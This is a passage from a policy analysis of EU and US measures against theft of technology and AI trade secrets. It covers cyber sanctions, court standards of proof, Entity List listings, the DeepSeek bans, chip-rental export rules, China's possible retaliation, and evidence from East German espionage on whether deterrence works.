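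The EU has been much more direct about Russia. In July 2026 it accused the 16th Centre of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, of controlling several hacking groups. The Brussels Times reports that the statement included findings for individual countries, including spying on the French defence industry in 2025 and sabotage of heating and power plants in Poland. The Council of the EU also condemned criminals, activists and private companies linked to Russia, including some acting under its "instructions, direction or control", as quoted in Help Net Security's *EU and UK blacklist Russia’s cyber operators over efforts to destabilize Europe* (2026). Under international law, a state is responsible for groups that act on those terms, but the Council applied them only to some of the groups it condemned. Moscow denies the accusations.

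### How the EU imposes cyber sanctions

Suppose the Dutch government wants the EU to sanction a Chinese company that broke into a Dutch chip designer's network. Under the 2019 decision, the Netherlands can make the proposal itself or leave it to the High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief. All the governments in the Council then have to agree. The Council publishes the company's name and the reasons for listing it, and notifies the company. If the company sends observations in response, the Council has to review the listing. The Council doesn't warn the company beforehand, because the company could use the time to move its money.

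Everyone in the EU must then freeze any assets the company owns or controls, and nobody may give it money or economic resources, even indirectly, so a European supplier could not normally sell it equipment. If a European customer stops carrying out a contract because of the sanctions, the company cannot claim compensation. Listed individuals also may not enter or travel through the EU, though a country does not have to turn away its own citizens. National authorities can release frozen money for basic needs and lawyers' fees.

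The listings expire unless EU governments renew them. Digital Watch's *Council of the EU extends cyber sanctions framework until 2027* reports that in May 2026 the Council extended them to 18 May 2027, having already extended the legal framework to 18 May 2028. Renewal also requires unanimity, so a government under pressure from Beijing can demand at each renewal that a name come off the list. The Brussels Times (2026) reported that eight non-EU countries, including Norway and Ukraine, have promised to follow the renewed sanctions.

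The preamble also separates sanctions from attribution, so sanctioning a hacker does not amount to accusing his government. This probably makes it easier for 27 governments to agree. It also lets the hacker's government treat the matter as his own problem.

### Whether theft of secrets counts

The decision covers theft of commercial secrets by hacking, because its definition of a cyber-attack includes stealing data or intellectual property from an information system. The attack must have a "significant effect", and the criteria for this include the economic loss, the thief's economic gain and the nature of any commercially sensitive data. The theft of a leading model's weights would easily meet them. The decision lists critical infrastructure and government functions only as examples of what it protects, and the Council has already applied it to attacks on ordinary companies.

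Insiders are a harder case. An engineer who copies designs from his employer's server to a private account has permission to read the files but not to take them, so the copying could count as theft of data. The attack must also be an external threat, which it can be if the thief uses infrastructure outside the EU or acts with support or direction from someone there. An engineer in Eindhoven who uploads files to an American cloud account arguably meets the first condition, and one who copies them for a recruiter in Shanghai meets the second. North Koreans who get remote jobs under false names are easier to cover, since they work from abroad and obtained their access by deception. An employee who photographs a paper document or remembers a training method is not covered, because he has not attacked an information system.

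The Council has never used the sanctions against an insider, and sanctioning an engineer whom the police can arrest would achieve little. The recruiter would be a better target. The decision covers people who direct, assist, encourage or pay for an attack, and those associated with them. It does not clearly cover a company that had no part in the theft but later profits from the files.

Mass querying fits the definition least well. A company that distils a model through false accounts does gain access to an information system, and the developer could argue that it never authorised a customer who lied about their identity. But the developer's own system sent the answers in return for payment, and a court might well see a breach of contract rather than an attack. Most known complaints also come from American developers, and the decision allows sanctions for attacks on countries outside the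 EU only where the Council considers sanctions necessary for its foreign-policy aims. A European government that wanted to act against distillation would do better to propose a separate rule than to interpret this one more broadly.

### Thirty-nine listings

The Council of the EU's *Timeline* of cyber sanctions shows six rounds of listings between July 2020 and July 2026. By then the sanctions covered 27 people and 11 organisations, and the Council added one more organisation in November 2026. The table counts each listing once, under the main reason the Council gave.

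| Main reason | Russia | China | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of companies' commercial data | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Spying on governments and international bodies | 14 | 3 | 0 | 17 |
| Criminal malware and services for it | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Sabotage and disruption | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Other or mixed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 30 | 7 | 2 | 39 |

The first of the two listings in the "other" column is a North Korean company that the Council linked to the WannaCry ransomware and to thefts from banks. The second is an Iranian company, Emennet Pasargad, which the Council accused of, among other things, taking the subscriber database of the French magazine Charlie Hebdo and offering it for sale. Iran and North Korea, like China and Russia, have generally denied accusations of hacking.

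All three listings for theft of commercial data date from 30 July 2020 and concern Cloud Hopper, a series of break-ins at firms that run other companies' computer systems. American prosecutors had charged two Chinese men over the campaign in 2018. The Council listed one of them, Zhang Shilong, along with Gao Qiang and Huaying Haitai, a Tianjin company that had employed both Zhang and Gao. The Council found that the hackers had accessed commercially sensitive data of multinational companies on six continents, including some in the EU, and had caused significant economic loss. Unlike the American indictment, the Council's reasons did not mention the Ministry of State Security.

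The Council did not list any more Chinese individuals or companies until March 2026, more than five years later, when it added i-Soon, the Shanghai contractor whose files leaked in 2024, and the company's founders, Wu Haibo and Chen Cheng. The Council of the EU's *A Tanács (KKBP) 2026/588 határozata* (2026), the Hungarian text of the decision, describes a hackers-for-hire business that targeted Member States' critical infrastructure and government functions and sold classified information, but it does not identify the buyers.

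On the same day, the Council listed Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing security company. It found that the hacking group Flax Typhoon had used the company's products to get into at least 65,600 internet-connected devices in six Member States in 2022 and 2023. The Chinese government called the sanctions "unlawful" and told the EU to correct its mistake (Free Malaysia Today, *China calls latest EU cyber sanctions ‘unlawful’*, 2026). France described the listed companies as part of a private industry that equips hackers who target France and Europe (French Foreign Ministry, *Cybersecurity*, 2026). Such a contractor could steal a chip design for another customer, so the listings may deter some industrial theft, although the Council did not allege any.

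The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1714* (2026) added eight people and four organisations linked to Russia to the EU's cyber sanctions list in July 2026. They include two officers of Russian military intelligence and a front company, a hosting service for criminals, developers of malware that steals passwords, and activists who attacked a Danish water utility. The Brussels Times' *EU targets Russian-linked cyber attackers, asset freezes coordinated with UK* explains that news reports counted nine people because the Council listed another officer the same day under its separate sanctions against Russian destabilisation. The 12 new cyber listings did not include the FSB's 16th Centre, which the EU had just accused of years of spying.

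One of the four organisations, ML.Cloud, is registered in Riga, so the sanctions can apply to a firm inside the EU that helps attackers outside it. They could also apply to a foreign state's front company in the Netherlands.

In November 2026 the Council sanctioned NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that floods websites with traffic until they stop working. According to Libnanews' *Russian interference* (2026), the sanctions concern these attacks, which do not by themselves involve stealing data. The other 31 names announced that day fall under the separate Russian sanctions. Most of them are connected with a Moscow agency accused of running disinformation campaigns.

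The EU has sanctioned only one campaign of commercial theft in more than seven years, although its rules cover such thefts. Josep Borrell, then the High Representative, gave the European Parliament one explanation in *Chinese industrial espionage in the European Union* (Borrell, 2021), which was that industrial espionage is primarily a matter for national criminal law. Companies also hide thefts, and a government cannot propose sanctions for a theft it has not heard of. Russia is easier to sanction because its attacks on power plants and ministries are public, and since 2022 few European governments have had much trade with Russia left to protect.

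The listings also come late. The Council took five years to sanction the Russians it held responsible for the 2015 hack of the German parliament, and more than four years to list three Russian officers for stealing documents from Estonian ministries in 2020. In that time, a company that stole a chip design could have sold several generations of products.

### What the Council has to prove in court

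Anyone on the list can ask the EU's General Court in Luxembourg to remove them, and can appeal to the Court of Justice. The judges developed their test in cases about terrorism, Iran and Syria, and people listed for hacking have rarely brought challenges. In 2013 the Court of Justice ruled for Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the EU had listed as a supporter of al-Qaeda. It held that a listing needs a "sufficiently solid factual basis" and that the EU authority has to show its reasons are well founded, so the listed person does not have to prove innocence. A single reason is enough to uphold a listing if the evidence supports it.

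The EU Council can impose sanctions on a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires. In 2015, in a case about a Syrian businessman, the Court of Justice accepted a set of indications that were specific, precise and consistent with each other, and such a set can include press articles. The Council would not have to prove what a hacker intended when he copied a file, which was the point on which the espionage case against Ding failed.

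The EU Council must produce some evidence when a company challenges its sanctions in court. It once sanctioned an Iranian company, Fulmen, for allegedly installing electrical equipment at a secret nuclear site. When Fulmen sued, the Council offered no evidence because the information came from confidential sources. The Court of Justice ruled for Fulmen in 2013. It held that judges can examine secret material and decide how much weight to give it if the company cannot see it, but that a bare allegation is not enough.

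A government that proposes EU sanctions must provide evidence it is willing to show judges, or choose targets for which enough evidence is already public. The i-Soon case was unusually easy because the company's files were online and American prosecutors had published an indictment. In a theft from a European chip company, the best evidence would probably be the victim's network records, and many companies would not want those in a court file. A conviction in a national court would help, because the EU Council could rely on facts that judges had already established.

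### The American sanctions of October 2026

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since 5 January 2023, is a US sanctions law written specifically for the theft of trade secrets. It covers foreign people and companies that knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of American trade secrets, or gave the theft significant financial, material or technological support. The theft must pose a significant threat to American security, foreign policy or the economy. The president must impose at least five of twelve possible measures on a company, including an asset freeze, a ban on exports to it and a ban on large American bank loans. The law applies whether the thief hacked a server, copied files at work or carried out documents, and whether or not a foreign government was involved.

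The State Department had already used the law against a Russian dealer in software flaws when, on 19 October 2026, it applied it to five Chinese companies, apparently the first from China to be sanctioned under it. They were Zhisuan, which is Ding's start-up, its alleged backer MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates. According to the Associated Press, the department said that Zhisuan had engaged in or benefited from trade secret theft on or after 5 January 2023, and that MiraclePlus had given it seed capital in exchange for a stake. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious", denied that China's AI progress had anything to do with stolen secrets and promised unspecified "necessary measures".

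MiraclePlus denied that it had invested in Zhisuan. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that the firm also complained of receiving no warning and was trying to get the sanctions lifted through "candid communication". According to evidence at Ding's trial, he signed MiraclePlus's standard terms in November 2023, but that does not prove the firm paid. If it never did, its denial could be literally true, and the State Department's claim that it gave capital would be wrong. Bank records would show whether it paid, but neither side has published any.

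The case against Zhisuan also has a gap. The law covers only the files Ding took from January 2023 onwards, and Zhisuan did not legally exist until that October, after the uploads for which prosecutors charged him. The company could still have benefited from the files, or taken part in his copying that December, but the trial produced no evidence that he had shared them with anyone. The State Department pointed to his boasts about his experience at Google and about replicating its systems, but an engineer could make those boasts without any stolen documents.

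These weaknesses matter less than they would in a criminal trial. The sanctions law does not require a link to Beijing, so the government could impose sanctions even though the judge had acquitted Ding of economic espionage two months earlier. The Justice Department is appealing that acquittal. If MiraclePlus sued, an American court would mainly ask whether the decision to sanction it was arbitrary, and the government could show the court classified evidence that the firm would never see. EU judges can also examine secret evidence, but they would expect the Council to prove that the investment took place.

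The sanctions can do little harm to Zhisuan, which Ding's lawyers describe as defunct. MiraclePlus has much more to lose, because two of the many start-ups it invests in, the AI company SiliconFlow and the robot maker AgiBot, are considering listings in Hong Kong, where a sanctioned shareholder could put off international investors and banks. Other Chinese investors now have a reason to ask an engineer returning from Google where his designs came from, which partly removes the rewards that thieves like Ding count on. The law is harsh on investors that did not know about a theft, because its clause on financial support, unlike the one on thieves and beneficiaries, does not mention knowledge.

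The EU could not easily sanction investors who profit from stolen trade secrets. If an engineer took files from a Dutch company and then founded a start-up in Shanghai, his investors would have funded a business, not a cyber-attack, so the Council would have to argue that they were associated with him. Member States could close this gap by extending the sanctions criteria to people who knowingly profit from stolen trade secrets, however they were stolen. That would take a unanimous vote, and if an investor sued, the Council would have to prove both the theft and the profit. The change would probably still be worthwhile, because an investment fund is far more likely than a hacker in Chengdu to have money in Europe that the EU could freeze.

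## Export controls, market bans and retaliation

An asset freeze hurts only a company with money in the country that imposes it. A government can also refuse to sell technology to a foreign company, or refuse to buy the company's products. Officials can do either without proving a theft, and often without alleging one. This makes trade measures quick and broad, but they don't deter theft when the penalty is unrelated to it.

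### How the Entity List works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, maintains the Entity List. According to the Federal Register, a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides which companies go on it. A majority can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. To add a company, the committee needs only reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company has acted or may act against American security or foreign policy.

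A supplier needs a licence to sell American technology to a company on the US Entity List, and officials usually start from a presumption of refusal. The controls also cover American technology abroad, so they bind many European suppliers. The list restricts only what a company can buy, so listing DeepSeek would not stop Americans from using its models.

In March 2025, BIS added 80 organisations to its trade blacklist, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and six subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur (Tom's Hardware, *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*). BIS accused the academy of developing AI models and chips for the Chinese military, not of theft. China's foreign ministry condemned the listings.

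A listed company can avoid the restrictions by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS closed this gap by extending the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. Six weeks later it suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, after Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in Busan and China suspended its latest limits on rare-earth exports, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025).

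### Approved but not published

In June 2026 Reuters reported that the committee had approved DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies for the list in 2025, but that Commerce had not published the decisions. BIS had added no one to the list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. According to sources in the report, which The Straits Times carried as *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies for fear of a confrontation with Beijing. BIS did not explain the delay.

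The case against DeepSeek rested on allegations other than distillation. A State Department official had told Reuters in 2025 that the company supported China's military and intelligence services and had tried to get banned chips through shell companies in South-East Asia. DeepSeek could not be reached for comment. China's foreign ministry said it opposed using the list to suppress Chinese companies. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, quoted an expert who called the delay a positive signal.

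The delay probably mattered more for the obscure companies than for DeepSeek. American suppliers know what DeepSeek is, and export rules already bar it, as a Chinese company, from buying the best chips. Some of the other companies had allegedly supplied parts for Russian drones that came down in Poland, and a supplier might sell to one of them without knowing what the company does.

*US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft* (Güldoğan, 2026) states that Bessent's July threat over distillation, made five weeks after the report, included Entity List designations. It was already public that the same administration had been holding back an approved listing for DeepSeek since the previous year. The joint advisory in September accused six companies of distillation, but the October sanctions targeted Ding's business network and none of the six.

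BIS had already added one of them, Z.AI, to the Entity List in January 2025 under its earlier name, Zhipu, for allegedly helping to modernise the Chinese military. The company said the decision had no factual basis. If the advisory is right that Z.AI kept distilling American models, the listing did not stop it. Entity List restrictions do little against a company that buys a model's answers through resellers under false names.

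### Taking DeepSeek off government computers

On 20 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published an order that bars civilian federal agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they have. It had been in force since 24 July, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Contractors must check whether they or their subcontractors used DeepSeek in government work and report any use within three business days of finding it. Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek for anything else. Separate, narrower orders from the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence cover their own systems and give no reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

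DHS gave data security as its reason. DeepSeek keeps users' data on servers in China, where Beijing could demand it, and DHS thinks the models may also contain malware. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security". CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* points out that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models too.

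The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so an American company can run a copy on its own servers without sending anything to China. The data argument does not apply to such a copy, though the malware argument might.

The order does little to punish DeepSeek for distillation, which was not among the reported reasons. The company gives its models away, and the Commerce Department, the Navy and several states had already banned them from government devices. The order may do more harm to DeepSeek's reputation, because companies that hope for federal contracts now have a reason to avoid its models altogether.

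### Renting chips abroad

American rules have restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that such rentals would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

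BIS released a rule on 16 November 2026 to restrict these rentals, and it took effect three days later. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes two main controls, one of which requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS thinks the risk of diversion to China is too high. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports.

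The other control applies in every country, including EU Member States. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100 chip is rated at about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. That is a little over a third of the computing power of the 2,048 chips on which DeepSeek reported training its V3 model.

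The limit still applies if a Chinese company splits its work between linked data centres or has a company elsewhere train a model for it. Data centres that already rent a "significant volume" of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops, are exempt.

BIS also said that part of the ban was not new. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now maintains that its existing rules always required a licence for chips if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing. BIS advised companies that had read the rules differently to report themselves.

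The chip rule is effective at denying companies chips, but it is a weak punishment because it depends on where a company is based, not on what it has done. ByteDance, which reportedly banned distillation, faces the same limit as the six companies accused of it, so the rule gives none of them a reason to refrain from distillation.

Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that, under the rule, Commerce will also monitor countries that tolerate evasion and consider import restrictions against them. Singapore's government said it was studying the rule carefully and did not condone using Singapore to evade other countries' laws.

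### Megaspeed

On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Megaspeed had bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. One of the other six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly an Alibaba unit. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

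Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Justice Department was conducting a criminal investigation but had not charged the company when BIS listed it. American officials also suspect a former executive of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies this, and no court has examined the allegation.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, criticized the listing because BIS had left out Footnote 4, which extends a listing to foreign-made goods produced with American technology. Most Nvidia processors are made in Taiwan, so he thought the listing would barely affect Megaspeed's supply. BIS disagreed, saying that any export of advanced AI chips to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever they were made (Gulf News, *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*). BIS seems to be right about the advanced chips, because a separate worldwide rule covers them. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed,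 but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* notes that Megaspeed might still be able to buy some weaker foreign-made processors and networking equipment.

The greater weakness was the delay. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024, but BIS did not act until 17 months after Nvidia, the main supplier, stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Bessent said the Treasury had wanted the listing for months and blamed Commerce, which he said "had the pen". The Malaysian government then went beyond what the list can do, saying it would advise the country's data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies.

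### What the EU and its members can restrict

The EU controls exports mainly through its 2021 regulation on dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Exporters need a licence from their national authority to send anything on the regulation's common list outside the EU. The list mostly follows international agreements, but Russia can block additions to the most important one, the Wassenaar Arrangement, so governments have also acted without it. The Netherlands had already withheld ASML's most advanced machines from China, and since September 2023 it has also required licences for some less advanced ones. In 2025 the EU added more chipmaking equipment, advanced chips and quantum computers to the common list.

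The regulation counts emailing a controlled design abroad as an export. An engineer in Eindhoven who sends such a file to Shanghai without a licence breaks export law, whoever owns the file and whoever asked for it. A prosecutor has to show that the file contained listed technology, which is much easier than proving that the engineer intended to help the Chinese government. However, the list does not cover AI model weights. The United States introduced a control on exporting weights in January 2025, announced in May that it would not enforce it, and formally removed it in the November chip rule.

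The EU has no general equivalent of the Entity List. Its Russia sanctions come closest, banning almost all exports of dual-use goods to a list of companies that includes Chinese firms accused of supplying Russia's arms industry. Member States could create a similar list for technology theft, but they would have to agree unanimously if they based it on foreign-policy sanctions.

Several EU member states have restricted DeepSeek on privacy or security grounds. Italy's data-protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data in January 2025, after DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Netherlands told its civil servants not to use the app. Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content in June 2025 because it sent users' data to China, and the Czech government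 banned DeepSeek's products from the state administration the following month. These limits protect Europeans' data, but a company can avoid most of them by storing the data in Europe. None of them gives it a reason to stop distilling other developers' models.

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU identify countries of concern and restrict high-risk suppliers from them in critical sectors. Mobile operators would have three years to remove key equipment made by those suppliers. The proposal is not binding until Parliament and the Council agree on a text. Until then, governments have only the EU's voluntary 2020 guidelines on 5G networks, which they have applied unevenly. Huawei, the obvious target, objected that the proposal would exclude suppliers because of their country of origin rather than on evidence. A supplier could be high-risk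 without having stolen anything, so these restrictions, too, would protect European networks more than they would punish theft.

### Could espionage trigger the Anti-Coercion Instrument?

The Anti-Coercion Instrument (Regulation 2023/2675) lets the EU retaliate against economic coercion. Under Article 2, it applies when a non-EU country uses or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a Member State adopt, change or drop a particular act, "interfering in the legitimate sovereign choices of the Union or a Member State". The EU must also consider how severe the measure is, whether it fits a pattern, and whether the country has a legitimate concern and tried to settle it in good faith.

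Espionage by itself does not meet this test, because a thief makes no demand and usually hopes that the victim's government will never find out. The instrument becomes relevant when a government responds to a theft and the accused state tries to make that government back down.

| What the foreign state does | Could the instrument apply? |
|---|---|
| Secretly steals a chip design | No, it demands nothing |
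| Stops mineral exports until a Member State drops a prosecution | Yes |
| Threatens to publish stolen files unless a law changes | Probably not, unless the threat affects trade or investment |
| Makes a company share technology to enter its market | Not unless it aims to change a government's decision |
| Blocks exports after an EU sanction, without stating a demand | Only if the EU can show the purpose |

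If the instrument applies, the Commission has about four months to examine the case. The Council then decides whether there is coercion, normally within eight weeks. It votes by qualified majority, so no single government can block the decision. The EU must seek a settlement before the Commission can impose countermeasures, which include tariffs, export controls, exclusion from public contracts, and limits on investment or intellectual property rights.

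Under its Anti-Coercion Instrument, the EU needs about six months before it can impose countermeasures. China's block on Nexperia's exports lasted about a month. Had the block continued, car factories would have run out of chips long before the EU could respond. The instrument may still deter a state that expects a long dispute, because that state would eventually face countermeasures. The EU did not use it over Nexperia. In January 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs on several European countries over Greenland, but he withdrew the threat before the EU had acted on French calls to use the instrument.

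### What Beijing could do in return

On 26 October 2026, a week after the American sanctions on Zhisuan and MiraclePlus, China's commerce ministry published draft rules on protecting Chinese trade secrets. According to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), the ministry could act against a foreign company or person whose infringement harms China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or poses a "real threat" to them. It could bar them from new investment and trade with China, refuse entry to their staff and revoke work permits. The ministry took comments until 24 November, so the rules are probably still a draft in early December.

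The draft is broad because the ministry would investigate, judge and punish by itself, and could act before any harm occurred. A European company that hired an engineer from a Chinese competitor could be accused much as MiraclePlus was. But the ministry could lift its measures if the company stopped the infringement or paid compensation, so the company would know how to end them.

Beijing could also retaliate without these rules, because it has acquired several other powers since the Busan truce, according to The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026). Regulations from April 2026 let it act against foreign countries and companies that discriminate against its supply chains, and against states that apply their export controls beyond their borders. Its measures against Japan show how it might treat a single country. In January it began restricting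 exports of heavy rare earths, and magnets that contain them, to Japanese companies. In February it banned exports of dual-use goods to 20 Japanese organisations that it said supplied the military.

Lithuania has already faced similar pressure. After it let Taiwan open a representative office in Vilnius under its own name in 2021, Lithuanian goods disappeared from China's customs system, and companies elsewhere in Europe reported pressure to stop using Lithuanian parts. China denied coercion. Lithuania sold little to China, so the pressure on its customers, including German manufacturers, was a greater threat than losing those sales. The EU complained to the World Trade Organization in 2022 but later let the case lapse.

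The Netherlands has more to lose, since China accounted for about a third of ASML's machine sales in 2025. Beijing could order fewer machines, although its chipmakers need them, or it could withhold rare earths that ASML's suppliers use. Retaliation can also hurt a country that had nothing to do with the dispute. After the EU put tariffs on Chinese electric cars in 2024, China imposed duties on European brandy, which is mostly French, and on pork, much of it Spanish. China called these ordinary anti-dumping measures.

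### When a threat is withheld

Fear of such retaliation is a reasonable motive for holding back. Washington's truce with China reportedly rested on an unwritten agreement that the United States would impose no new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals. Defence and car manufacturers need those minerals, and listing DeepSeek would have had little practical effect.

However, the inequality from the first section implies that restraint weakens deterrence. Suppose a government identifies the state behind 40 per cent of thefts and always punishes it, so that q is 0.4. If it punishes only one in four of the cases it identifies, q falls to 0.1, and the penalty has to be four times as large to deter the same theft. Withholding one penalty also weakens the threat of others, because Beijing learns that it can get them shelved by offering minerals, without doing anything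 about theft.

Keeping a penalty in reserve may deter a company more than imposing it, since a company that has already been listed has less to lose, but only if the company knows about the threat and can avoid the penalty by changing its behaviour. The committee's approval of DeepSeek's listing was secret until the press reported it, and nobody had set a condition that DeepSeek could meet. The listing served as leverage in a trade dispute, and it could not also deter theft.

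Fears of retaliation may have been exaggerated, at least in the short run. China's foreign ministry promised "necessary measures" after the November chip rule, a much harsher measure than listing DeepSeek. Yet on 24 November Beijing extended its pause on restricting exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said that action was still possible, and the truce runs only to 10 January 2027, so a week of restraint is weak evidence that Beijing will not retaliate.

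Before threatening a trade penalty, a Member State should therefore decide whether it can bear the likely response. It should also say publicly what the accused company or government must do to avoid the penalty. Retaliation is easier to bear if the state's industries have another supplier, which European carmakers lacked when China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips.

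## Whether deterrence has worked

The evidence on deterrence is indirect, because nobody can count the thefts that a threat prevented, and victims discover only some of the thefts that happen. The value of what the thieves take determines how strong a deterrent has to be. Economists have estimated that value for one former country.

### What East Germany gained from spying

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) estimates what East Germany's spying was worth, using a surviving database kept by the Stasi, its ministry for state security. The database records 189,725 items of scientific and technical information from nearly 3,000 informants in the West. Each item has a date and keywords such as "Microelectronics" or "IBM", which Glitz and Meyersson used to sort the items into 16 industries. They then tested whether an industry that received more stolen information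 closed more of its productivity gap with the same industry in West Germany over the next three years. Productivity here means the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and machinery. They adjusted for the size of the gap at the start and for patent applications on both sides, a rough measure of each industry's own research.

Glitz and Meyersson tested in two ways whether the Stasi had sent its informants to industries that were going to catch up anyway. First, they used only the flow of information expected from informants already in place in 1970, who had not been recruited with the priorities of the 1980s in mind. Second, they looked at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting, for instance because they had retired. Both methods gave a larger effect than the simple comparison. The stolen information also had no clear effect on the gap between West Germany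 and 18 other developed countries, as one would expect given that East Germany did not share it with them.

Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimated that without its industrial espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the return on that espionage at roughly €10 billion a year.

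The estimate changed a lot before publication. In the 2017 draft, West German productivity was 189 per cent above East German productivity, and the gap would have been 6.3 percentage points wider without spying. That wider gap would have lowered East Germany's relative productivity by only about 2 per cent. ITIF (2020), an American think tank, quotes 10.3 per cent from another version of the working paper. Spying probably helped East Germany, but the size of the benefit is hard to estimate even with nearly complete records of what the spies sent.

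ITIF also cites a cost of €11 million for a programme that returned €5.8 billion, more than 500 times as much. That cost looks too low. The Stasi's technology department had about 260 full-time staff by the end of 1988, so €11 million would be about €42,000 for each of them, with nothing left for informants or for the factories that had to turn documents into products. Even if the true cost was 20 times higher, the programme returned 26 times what it cost. West Germany would have needed an expected penalty, q × S, of more than €5 billion to make it unprofitable.

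### How far this applies to AI

Some of the findings fit AI well. Most of East Germany's gains came from relatively few high-quality items, and an AI training method can be short but very valuable. The gains were larger in industries already close to the West German level, and the best Chinese AI developers are close to their American competitors. East Germany also turned to spying largely because Western export controls stopped it from buying technology. ASML's chief executive has warned of the same effect in chipmaking.

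However, East Germany had few lawful ways to get Western technology. A Chinese AI developer can read published research, download open models and hire engineers who trained abroad, so it gains less from stolen secrets. Speed also matters more in AI. In November 1986 Carl Zeiss Jena, an East German state company, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and informants delivered the main material between May and September 1988. Model weights would have lost most of their value after such a delay.

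Stolen technology can also be hard to use. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) notes that the Soviet Union's thefts often led to technical dead ends. Glitz and Meyersson found that East German spying tended to displace the country's own research.

These differences make it risky to apply the East German figures to China. Lee-Makiyama's *Stealing Thunder*, a late-2017 paper for the Brussels think tank ECIPE, did so and put the gain from spying at €96 billion a year. That calculation assumes that a huge economy trading with the whole world would benefit from spying in the same proportion as a small one under embargo. It also uses the economists' 2017 estimate, which they later revised sharply upwards.

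More recent data cover the victims in more detail than the thieves. The draft paper *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) collects 164 known attempts to steal secrets from companies in the United States and attributes 79 per cent of them to China. The semiconductor industry was the most frequent target. Within five years of a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending were about 40 per cent lower than those of comparable companies in its industry. Companies suffered no such loss when the thieves failed to deliver anything, which suggests that the thefts caused the damage.

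American exports in the targeted industries fell by 60 per cent over ten years, while Chinese exports in the same industries fell at first and then recovered, with no net gain. The American decline seems too large to blame entirely on the known thefts. If the finding about China is right, V may be much lower than the victims' losses suggest. But exports are a poor measure of what a government wants from AI, such as better weapons or models for use at home.

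Kao and Tadepalli also found that victims lost less revenue in industries that spend heavily on research, probably because technology there goes out of date quickly. AI is such an industry, so a state that steals an AI model has less time to profit from it than one that steals a paint formula.

### The promise of 2015

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. The promise did not cover theft by recruited employees, or spying for military and political purposes. Weeks earlier, American newspapers had reported that the White House was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that profited from hacking. The Chinese government knew about this threat and how to avert it, whereas nobody had told DeepSeek how to avoid being put on the Entity List.

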